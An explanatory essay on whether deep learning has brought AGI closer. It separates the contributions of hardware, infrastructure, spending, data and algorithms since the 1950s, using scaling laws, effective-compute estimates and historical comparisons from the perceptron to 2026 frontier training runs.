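# Has deep learning brought AGI closer? Separating hardware, infrastructure and algorithmic progress since the 1950s

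## What has changed since the 1950s, and what "closer to AGI" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, trains neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. A training program repeatedly adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, to improve the network's outputs. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether progress in AI is progress toward AGI, and the success of deep learning has intensified the argument.

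Sceptics argue that computers have improved so much that almost any method would look better today than it did in 1960. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that training a notable system took about 30,000 arithmetic operations in the early 1950s and close to 10²⁴ by 2022. Several ingredients of current systems are also decades old. On this view, the field may understand intelligence little better than it once did, and its results may show only what old ideas do on bigger machines. The usual reply is that the ideas changed too, and that a modern data centre running the methods of 1960 would achieve very little.

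### The main ideas in order

- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron adds up weighted inputs, gives a yes or no depending on the total, and shifts its weights after each mistake.
- 1986: Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known after others had found versions of it, works backwards from an error through many layers to find how much each weight contributed.
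- 1989: Yann LeCun's convolutional networks slide the same small pattern detector across a whole image, so that a feature learned in one corner counts everywhere.
- 1997: The LSTM (long short-term memory) of Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber goes through a sequence one item at a time and learns what to store in a running memory.
- 2012: AlexNet, a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained on two graphics processors, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
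- 2017: The transformer, a design from researchers at Google, lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others, so that a computer can process the whole passage at once during training.
- 2020: With GPT-3, OpenAI showed that a large transformer with no training except predicting text could do many tasks after a few examples in its input.
- 2024: Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, practise on problems with checkable answers and learn to write out long intermediate steps before they reply.

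The dates mark landmarks rather than first inventions. Kunihiko Fukushima, for instance, had built a forerunner of the convolutional network by 1980. The newest language models still rely on backpropagation to set their weights, which is much of the reason the sceptical case is at all persuasive.

### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Researchers need a common measure to compare old and new systems. For language models, they usually use pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, on average. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns by predicting text.

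Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each position, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then average the results. Suppose a model gave 0.25 to "really" after seeing "I", then 0.8 to "like" and 0.5 to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, so the loss is 0.77. If the model had given "chocolate" 0.8 instead, the loss would be 0.61. A lower loss is better, but the loss on real text can't reach zero because writers have real choices about what to put next.

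Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same problem. The more probability a model puts on the words that appear, the fewer bits a code built on that model needs to store them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token (a word or fragment of a word). The steps look small, but they compound. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the actual passage about ten billion times more probable in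 the model's eyes, so to speak. Comparisons across models need some care, since OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how loss falls as training grows. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite the finding of Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish that a language model's loss follows a power law in compute (the number of arithmetic operations used) over several orders of magnitude. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, say, then ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, an 11 per cent fall, and the next tenfold increase takes off another 11 per cent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind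 gave a more detailed version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants found by experiment. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from this formula to estimate how much more efficiently newer models use their weights and data.

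None of these formulas shows which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's curve.

Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining, so it can't measure all of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. That stage can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that at a fixed loss, 19 open-weight reasoning models,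 whose weights anyone can download, still gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year. By that comparison, loss misses about half of the improvement, though Ivanov is unsure whether the ratio holds inside the closed laboratories.

### Dividing the credit

The changes since the 1950s fall into five categories: spending, hardware, infrastructure, data and algorithms. Spending is the money that goes into one training run, or into the field. Hardware is the performance of the chips themselves, in operations per second or per dollar. Infrastructure is whatever makes many chips usable together, such as memory, networks, data centres, compilers and programming frameworks. These first three categories make up the resources. Algorithmic progress means better methods of learning or inference.

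Algorithms are the awkward entry, because nobody can read an idea's worth off a price list. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the standard way round this, which is to convert an improvement into the compute it saves. The compute-efficiency gain of a new method is how many times less compute it needs than an older method to reach the same performance. Take the power law above. If a new method has an 11 per cent lower loss at equal compute, the old method needs ten times the compute to catch up, and the gain is 10. Multiplying actual compute by this gain yields effective compute, the amount that the older method would have needed. Written out in full:

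effective compute = dollars × peak operations per dollar × share of peak achieved × compute-efficiency gain

The third factor is there because chips spend part of their time idle, waiting for data from memory or from each other, and good infrastructure reduces the waiting. With invented round numbers the sum goes like this:

| | Earlier run | Later run | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars (spending) | 1 million | 100 million | 100× |
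| Peak operations per dollar (hardware) | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10× |
| Share of peak achieved (infrastructure) | 20% | 40% | 2× |
| Actual compute | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2,000× |
| Compute-efficiency gain (algorithms) | 1 | 10 | 10× |
| Effective compute | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁶ | 20,000× |

In this table, resources grew 2,000-fold and algorithms improved tenfold, which means that algorithms supplied 1 of the 4.3 powers of ten, or nearly a quarter. Some disagreements over percentages are only about which of these two correct descriptions to use. The factors also depend on each other. Infrastructure accounts for only 2× in the table, but without fast networks between chips, nobody could usefully spend 100 million dollars on a single run.

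The cost of training a model can fall because of better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware, as well as a reduction in the operations required. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy as cheaply as possible. Less than a year after the contest was announced, entrants had cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown measured a tenfold reduction in the operations needed for the same accuracy, but over a different period, so one can't simply divide one figure by the other.

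The identity has no term for data, so published estimates usually fold better data into the last factor, the compute-efficiency gain. The Epoch AI newsletter post, which gives a personal view and not the group's, tentatively attributes most of what people call algorithmic progress to data, and so prefers the name "software progress". Post-training, meaning reinforcement learning and everything else after pretraining, is also poorly covered, because laboratories publish too little about the compute they use for it. The compute-efficiency gain can also vary with scale, because some improvements save a larger or smaller multiple of compute as runs grow. When the multiple grows, part of the credit for the gain belongs to whoever paid for the bigger run.

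Some newer methods also have abilities that the older ones cannot gain with any amount of compute. A network with two layers can learn "one or the other but not both", but a single-layer perceptron cannot, however long it trains, because no weighted sum with a threshold separates those cases. The compute-efficiency gain is infinite or undefined, so it cannot usefully be multiplied with other gains. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

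The same problem came up at the frontier in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had measured on its own code. They found that the loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The acceleration could have come from new ideas or from more resources. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests as a default hypothesis that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the trouble, applied two years of ordinary research at once and put its unused compute to work. This is reasonable, but outsiders have no good way to test it because OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka asked for the same plot against training compute, which one would need to start separating the effects of ideas and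 resources.

### Three senses of "closer"

Suppose the ledger were complete. It still wouldn't say whether AGI is closer, because people mean at least three things by the word.

"Closer to AGI" may mean that AI systems now do more of what people can do. This is the easiest sense to measure, at least roughly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures had sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023. The cause seems to be reasoning models, whose scores climbed two to three times as fast as those of other models. The main worry is that developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it as useful elsewhere.

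People who say AGI is closer may mean that fewer conceptual problems remain, that is, things nobody yet knows how to make a machine do, even in principle. These problems are hard to count because nobody has a full list. Solving one can also have no visible effect on what systems do, as when somebody works out a learning rule that no computer of the day can run at a useful size.

Or they may mean that the expected wait is shorter, which depends on both the distance left and the speed of progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers these separately for a narrower milestone, the full automation of AI research, and concludes from recent evidence that the remaining distance is shorter than Davidson had thought and that progress is faster. If investors doubled every training budget tomorrow, the expected wait might well fall, though no system would yet do anything new and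 no conceptual problem would have been solved.

AGI could be closer in any of these senses even if the algorithms are old. In 2012, AlexNet combined convolution and backpropagation, both more than twenty years old by then, with graphics processors and over a million labelled photographs. It also used some newer techniques, but even if the hardware and data deserve all the credit, programs could now recognise things in pictures that earlier programs could not. If AGI needs only known methods at a larger scale, cheaper computing shortens the wait by removing the one remaining obstacle. The list of conceptual problems may also have shrunk, since discovering that an old idea is enough to solve a problem removes it from the list, just as a new idea would.

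Fast algorithmic progress doesn't by itself show that AGI is closer either. Hernandez and Brown describe software for mixed-integer programming, the mathematics of choosing whole-number quantities at the lowest cost, as when an airline assigns aircraft to routes. On a benchmark of 1,892 such problems, with the hardware held fixed, the software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The total gain was several hundred thousand-fold, against about 1,500-fold from better chips over the same period. The benchmark's designer ran a company that sold one of these programs and had reason to show large gains. But even if the true gain were a hundredth of that figure, a program could schedule aircraft thousands of times faster without gaining any other ability. Language models are a less clear case, because a single trained network serves many tasks, and some of what makes it better at one carries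 over to others.

### Where the views part

There are four competing views of this history. The first is that most of the progress came from hardware, infrastructure and money, which gave fairly simple learning methods the scale they had always needed. The second is that learning algorithms have improved quickly, and that machines would have achieved far less without those improvements. The third is that the deeper advances are in probabilistic graphical models, which represent the direct dependencies between variables, and in causal methods, which are used to predict the effects of actions. The fourth is that deep learning, however good it gets, lacks something that general intelligence needs.

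Those who credit the machines and those who credit the algorithms disagree about what the measured efficiency gains consist of, and about whether old algorithms would have worked on modern machines. The other two camps' positions depend more on whether neural networks learn objects, causes and rules from their data, and on whether the measured gains are steps toward general intelligence.

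## The view that hardware, infrastructure and money did most of the work

People who credit hardware usually start by pointing out that researchers had backpropagation, convolution and the LSTM by 1997, but the results were modest for years. Reading handwritten cheques was among the best of them. Meanwhile, the price of computation collapsed, engineers learned to make thousands of chips work on one problem, and companies became willing to pay for it. On this view, most of the ideas existed before the computing power needed to make them work well.

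### Moravec's comparison with the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. He began with the retina, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina handles about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects edges and motion at every point. A vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

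The last step is the weakest, since it assumes that all brain tissue does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The estimate also depends on the programs of the 1990s. If a program had been able to detect edges in ten instructions, the estimate for the whole brain would have been ten times lower.

The history Moravec attached to the estimate is more persuasive. General computer power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at around 1 MIPS throughout. Funding was tight and the number of research groups grew, so laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. About 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 in 1990. Then the power available to a single program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text, recognised speech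 and steered vehicles started to work.

The most effective methods changed as computers got faster. Moravec reports that at 1 MIPS, programs carefully written by hand did best. By 100 MIPS, programs had more adjustable settings than a programmer could tune, and learning programs tuned them better. Text recognition went through this change, from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to programs that learned from examples.

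Chess comes closest to a controlled test of whether hardware held AI back. Computer companies kept lending their best machines to chess programmers, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stalled. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. But chess has exact rules, and programmers already knew how to turn speed into better play, so a speech researcher with a supercomputer in 1975 might not have done as well.

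Moravec predicted that 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, would reach home computers before 2030. A graphics card costing around $1,000 now performs roughly 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, so the hardware forecast was about right. But this hardware was not enough. At the rate Moravec estimated for the brain, a person's brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years, whereas a large training run today takes about 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. Perhaps the estimate for the brain is too low, our learning methods are very inefficient, or a model learns far more than one person does. Moravec did expect something like this. He predicted that factories would train robot minds on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots, then copy the result.

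### Methods that keep improving with scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draws advice for researchers from this kind of history (Sutton, 2019). He describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helps for a while, but then progress levels off and a more general method using much more computation eventually overtakes them. In a US defence research competition on speech recognition in the 1970s, for instance, programs that used knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

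Sutton thinks researchers make this mistake because they plan as if their computers will stay the same. That assumption is nearly true over the two or three years of a project but badly wrong over slightly longer periods.

Sutton's essay picks out two kinds of method, search and learning, that seem to keep improving as computation grows. Both are algorithms, and Sutton does not claim that any method works with enough compute. Even the modern vision systems he describes keep convolution and some other built-in assumptions. Within days of the essay's publication, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *A Better Lesson* that people had designed convolution into the networks. The lesson from vision seems to be that researchers should build in far fewer assumptions, but still some.

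In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes a bolder claim, called the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once we have a network design that works in much the same way on everything, we can train ever larger versions and sophisticated behaviour will appear, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks at once.

Branwen argues that text prediction might get this far because a model can make the last small improvements only by learning something like reasoning. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. After that the model must learn which words go together, then grammar, then subtler things. Always getting "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character over guessing, and keeping track of who in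 a story is dead saves even less. People need about 0.7 bits, so whatever separates a fluent model from a person lies in these last small savings.

Branwen admits that this used to be unconvincing, because a model might need more text than exists or might go on memorising facts forever. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and used a design from 2018. Branwen calls that design obsolete and thinks OpenAI kept it mostly because its engineers had already debugged the infrastructure. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to do so. Its training run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017.

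Branwen also describes a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind as it was in 2020. On this view, AGI needs a number of separate parts, something like the modules of a brain, and researchers still have to invent each one. Compute is important because it helps them search, so they can now work through the remaining conceptual problems faster. Under the strong hypothesis, almost no such problems remain.

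### Why the same history leads people to opposite conclusions

Moravec and Branwen both think this history has brought AGI closer. Moravec expected humanlike robots to be possible before 2050, and Branwen thinks intelligence depends mostly on reaching the right scale. Sutton's essay gives no date, but if general methods improve whenever computing gets cheaper, cheaper computing is progress toward AGI.

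Many people accept that hardware produced the progress but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. In 1997 IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton recalls that chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game said brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. According to Moravec, Deep Blue's own builders did not claim it was intelligent. If speed merely replaced understanding in chess, then we learned very little from the win about how to do anything else, and for a long time it didn't lead to much else.

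The economist Brad DeLong takes a position in between. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), he accepts that compute plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue, and what we should do about the others. The question is a fair one for Sutton, because the examples in his essay can't show where general methods stop winning. All four are fields where those methods had already won by 2019, and in all four it is fairly easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

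### Cheaper and more specialised arithmetic

The growth in hardware is undisputed. Moravec calculated that $1,000 bought a thousand times more computation in 1940 than in 1900, and a million times more in 1980 than in 1940. Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron in 1958 on an IBM 704, which performed at most about 12,000 floating-point operations a second and cost about $2 million, or roughly $22 million in today's money. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs about $30,000. It is about 80 billion times as fast as the IBM 704 and, after adjusting for inflation, costs less than a seven-hundredth as much.

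Part of that gain comes from using more specialized chips. Deep Blue's chips examined 200 million chess positions a second, which would have taken a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, but for any purpose except chess Deep Blue was a 1,000-MIPS machine. Graphics processors and Google's TPUs (chips for neural networks, in use since 2015) are less specialized than Deep Blue's chips. They are extremely fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and much less impressive at other things.

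Lower precision has also made chips faster. A circuit that multiplies short numbers is far smaller than one that multiplies long numbers, so many more fit on a chip. The H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers and nearly 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The rounding does little harm in most neural networks, but it is a problem for many physical simulations. Halving the length again used to double the speed, but Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the gain on Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 4.4 times.

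So "hardware progress" in AI is partly progress at one kind of calculation, large low-precision matrix multiplication. A method that consists of these multiplications gets the full gain, but one that follows long chains of exact logical steps gets perhaps a thousandth of it.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

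### Memory, networks and software

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached it, and moving numbers has improved more slowly than multiplying them. Nvidia's published specifications for two of its data-centre chips show the gap:

| | P100 (2016) | B200 (2024) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 106× |
| Bytes per second from memory | 0.73 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² | 11× |
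| Bytes per second to and from other chips | 0.16 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹² | 11× |

The P100 could do 29 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, and the B200 can do about 280. If a program used each 16-bit weight it read for only one multiplication and one addition, it would do one operation per byte, and the B200's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Multiplying two large matrices avoids this, because the chip uses every number it fetches hundreds or thousands of times. Training a transformer consists mostly of such multiplications, which is a large part of why the design suits modern machines.

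The amount of memory has fallen behind too. Moravec noticed that computers had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, from the first electronic machines to the supercomputers of the 1990s. If we count one operation as one instruction, a B200 would need over two million gigabytes to match that ratio, but it has fewer than 200. Engineers compensate by linking chips together, and estimates in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* suggest that developers choose a model's size partly to fit the memory that closely linked chips can share. That memory ranges from 0.64 terabytes for a server of eight H100s to about 1,800 terabytes for a full pod of 9,216 of Google's newest TPUs.

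GPT-3 was already far too big to train on one chip. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself and the running figures used to adjust it. GPT-3's 175 billion weights therefore needed about 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 88 of the 32-gigabyte chips of the day before storing anything else. There are three common ways to divide the work: give each group of chips different text and average their corrections to the weights, split each matrix across chips, or put successive layers on successive chips. Large runs combine all three. Each method sends a lot of data over the network, and one slow link can hold up thousands of chips.

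The software that manages this took decades to build. In 1957, IBM released a compiler for the programming language Fortran, which spared programmers from writing machine instructions by hand. It ran on the 704, the same computer that ran the perceptron. Nvidia's CUDA (2007) let people program graphics chips for general calculation without having to express it as graphics operations. In 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa described the core of automatic differentiation, in which a program records each step of a calculation, then works backwards through the record to find how much each input affected the result. Before tools such as Theano, TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2016) made this routine, a researcher with a new network design often had to derive the corrections by hand and then find the mistakes. Nvidia's Megatron-LM (2019) and Microsoft's DeepSpeed (2020) similarly simplified training across many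 chips.

Infrastructure's contribution is hard to capture in one number. The usual measure is the share of the hardware's peak speed that a training run achieves, which Google's researchers estimated at 21 per cent for GPT-3 and 46 per cent for their own PaLM two years later. That roughly twofold gain doesn't account for runs that were impossible before, or for small teams now being able to try an idea in an afternoon.

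### What developers spend

Sevilla and colleagues studied 121 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. The compute used in training doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and roughly every 6 months afterwards. The earlier pace is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. So for half a century training compute grew roughly as fast as chips improved, and the additional growth after 2010 must have come from higher spending.

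The doubling every 20 months found by Sevilla and colleagues would mean a 260,000-fold increase from 1960 to 1990, but Moravec says AI was stuck at 1 MIPS throughout that period. Both are probably roughly right, because Moravec measured the speed of the machines while Sevilla and colleagues counted all the operations in a training run. A researcher in 1960 might get five minutes on a shared computer. One with a workstation in 1988 could leave it running for a month, which gives over 8,000 times the operations at the same speed.

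Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. If chips improved by 49 per cent a year, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute and better chips for one quarter (3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2). This split is approximate because the two trends cover slightly different years. Much of the extra money went on larger clusters, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies as the main cause of growth since 2018. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth.

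Data centres have grown to match. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity worldwide has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

The compute used in a single training run may no longer be growing fivefold a year. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure by 机器之心, notes that people had tended to assume more. BackslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. GPT-4, released in March 2023,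 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. These models therefore used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4, while fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by more than a hundred over the same period.

That counts against the view that recent progress has come mostly from bigger training runs. Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them, which is still only 15 times GPT-4's total. The largest publicly known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is xAI's Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the other laboratories' algorithmic improvements.

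Defenders of the view can answer that a training run accounts for only part of what developers spend on compute. Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of its peak, enough for nearly fifty training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Developers use capacity on that scale to serve customers and to run experiments, which produce many of the better training recipes. If so, spending on compute paid for some of the progress credited to algorithms, though I don't think anyone outside the companies can say how much. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of current progress, but it counts compute for experiments as one of the sources of algorithmic progress.

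Spending is also a sceptic's best reason to expect a long wait. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost $1 trillion in about seven years, as much as the world now spends on AI equipment and buildings in a year. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at 49 per cent a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly six years instead of the current 17 months.

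### From the perceptron to a frontier run

Even without an exact record of the perceptron's compute, we can usefully estimate how much of the total increase in compute since the 1950s came from cheaper operations and how much from bigger budgets, but the estimate depends on many assumptions.

The estimate for 1958 assumes a simulated perceptron the size of Rosenblatt's later machine, the Mark I, which had 400 light sensors, each with up to 40 connections to the next layer. One picture therefore takes about 16,000 additions, plus perhaps 1,000 operations for the adjustable weights. In the public demonstration that year, the 704 learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after 50 attempts, which comes to 850,000 operations, or about 10⁶. If the program ran at a third of the 704's peak speed, it took about four minutes. With the machine's $22 million price spread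 over five years of continuous use, those four minutes cost about $35.

A 2026 training run of 10²⁶ operations, the top of the range that McCandlish gave for most Claude models, would need 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If the developer rented the chips at $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

| | Perceptron, 1958 | Frontier run, 2026 | Growth | Powers of ten |
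|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2026 dollars (spending) | 35 | 140 million | 4 million× | 6.6 |
| Peak operations per dollar (hardware) | 86,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹³× | 13.3 |
| Share of peak achieved (infrastructure) | 33% | 40% | 1.2× | 0.1 |
| Compute | 10⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰× | 20 |

Cheaper operations account for about two thirds of the increase and larger budgets for one third. Since 2020, by contrast, larger budgets have accounted for most of the increase.

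The budget row is a little misleading, because most of the 4-million-fold increase comes from using the machine for longer, not from its higher price. Finishing the modern run in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, which might cost $1.4 billion to buy and install, or about 65 times the inflation-adjusted price of the 704. But 90 days is about 31,000 times as long as the four minutes used in 1958. Nobody then would have given Rosenblatt a $2 million computer for three months to train one network. The remaining factor of two is the difference between renting chips and owning them.

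Different assumptions change the split, but not enough to overturn it. A run of 10²⁷ operations at the same price per operation would multiply the budget by ten. Excluding 16-bit arithmetic, because the 704 worked with 36-bit numbers, shifts a little over a factor of ten from hardware to spending. Including salaries would shift the split back toward hardware, since one programmer's monthly pay would far exceed the $35.

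### Whether using the compute is itself the advance

An objection to this view is that most methods could not have done anything useful with the resources measured in the table. For example, a single-layer perceptron trained with 10²⁶ operations still couldn't learn XOR ("one or the other but not both").

Extra compute adds little depth to an exhaustive search. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line needs 35 times the compute to look one move further, counting each player's turn as a move. Moravec's ten-million-fold increase adds between four and five moves. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, at best raises that to nine. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, even the full increase of 20 powers of ten would add only eight moves to an exhaustive search. The problem is worse in language, where a program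 that stored every possible ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10⁴⁷ entries.

A method that keeps gaining ability from more compute is therefore unusual, and finding one is an advance in algorithms. Branwen partly concedes this, recalling that in 2004 there were no general algorithms to which one could simply apply more compute. The contributions of compute and algorithms can also be impossible to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of a network work on each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. The larger saving requires both the design and the hardware to run it at that scale.

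Those who credit resources reply that the crucial advance happened long ago. Backpropagation lets a network with many layers make use of more data and computation, and researchers had it by 1986. On this view, neural networks looked weak afterwards because nobody could run big ones. Branwen also argues that many kinds of neural network turned out to scale, including convolutional networks and, surprisingly often, plain networks that connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. He thinks the recurrent networks that came before the transformer would probably have worked for language too, though less efficiently. Researchers could hardly have discovered any of this without large computers to experiment on, so in Branwen's account the algorithms followed the computing power.

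I find the point about discovery convincing. It explains why so many useful methods arrived soon after the machines that could run them, and it means that spending on compute also helped produce some of the ideas. But people still had to find those ideas, and how hard that was depends on how common scalable methods are. If they are as common as Branwen thinks, almost any competent field with today's data centres would have got to roughly where we are. If they are rare, the same data centres might have run programs that were very fast but never got much better. People can test part of this by running older networks on modern hardware.

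## The view that learning algorithms have improved quickly

In 2019, a researcher could train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the computation AlexNet needed. People who argue that algorithms have improved quickly usually start with this finding by Hernandez and Brown. The newer network reached the same accuracy on the same photographs, so neither faster chips nor a bigger budget can explain the reduction.

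On this view, methods have improved at least as fast as machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or 58-fold every ten years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. If that rate is right, a laboratory using ten-year-old methods would need about 20,000 times its competitors' compute to match their performance.

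In some older fields, people have compared hardware and algorithmic progress directly. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider studied programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They ran 2019 programs on computers from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that better algorithms had helped about as much as better hardware. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a finding that hardware did about twice as much as software to improve chess programs.

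The same swap is expensive with neural networks because someone has to retrain the old design at modern scale. Most researchers instead use existing models to estimate the gain, in two ways.

### Fixing a result and counting the arithmetic

The more direct way starts with a level of performance that an early model reached. The researcher finds later models that also reached it, works out how much compute each took to train, and keeps those that needed less than any before them. The rate of progress is how fast this minimum falls.

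Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute was needed to train a network to AlexNet's "top-5" accuracy of 79.1 per cent, the share of pictures for which the correct label was among the program's five best guesses. They trained 15 well-known network designs, mostly with freely available code and its suggested settings. For each design, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and by the number of passes through the set needed to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet (2018) 25 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. EfficientNet used half as many operations per picture as AlexNet and 22 times fewer passes. The compute required halved every 16 months.

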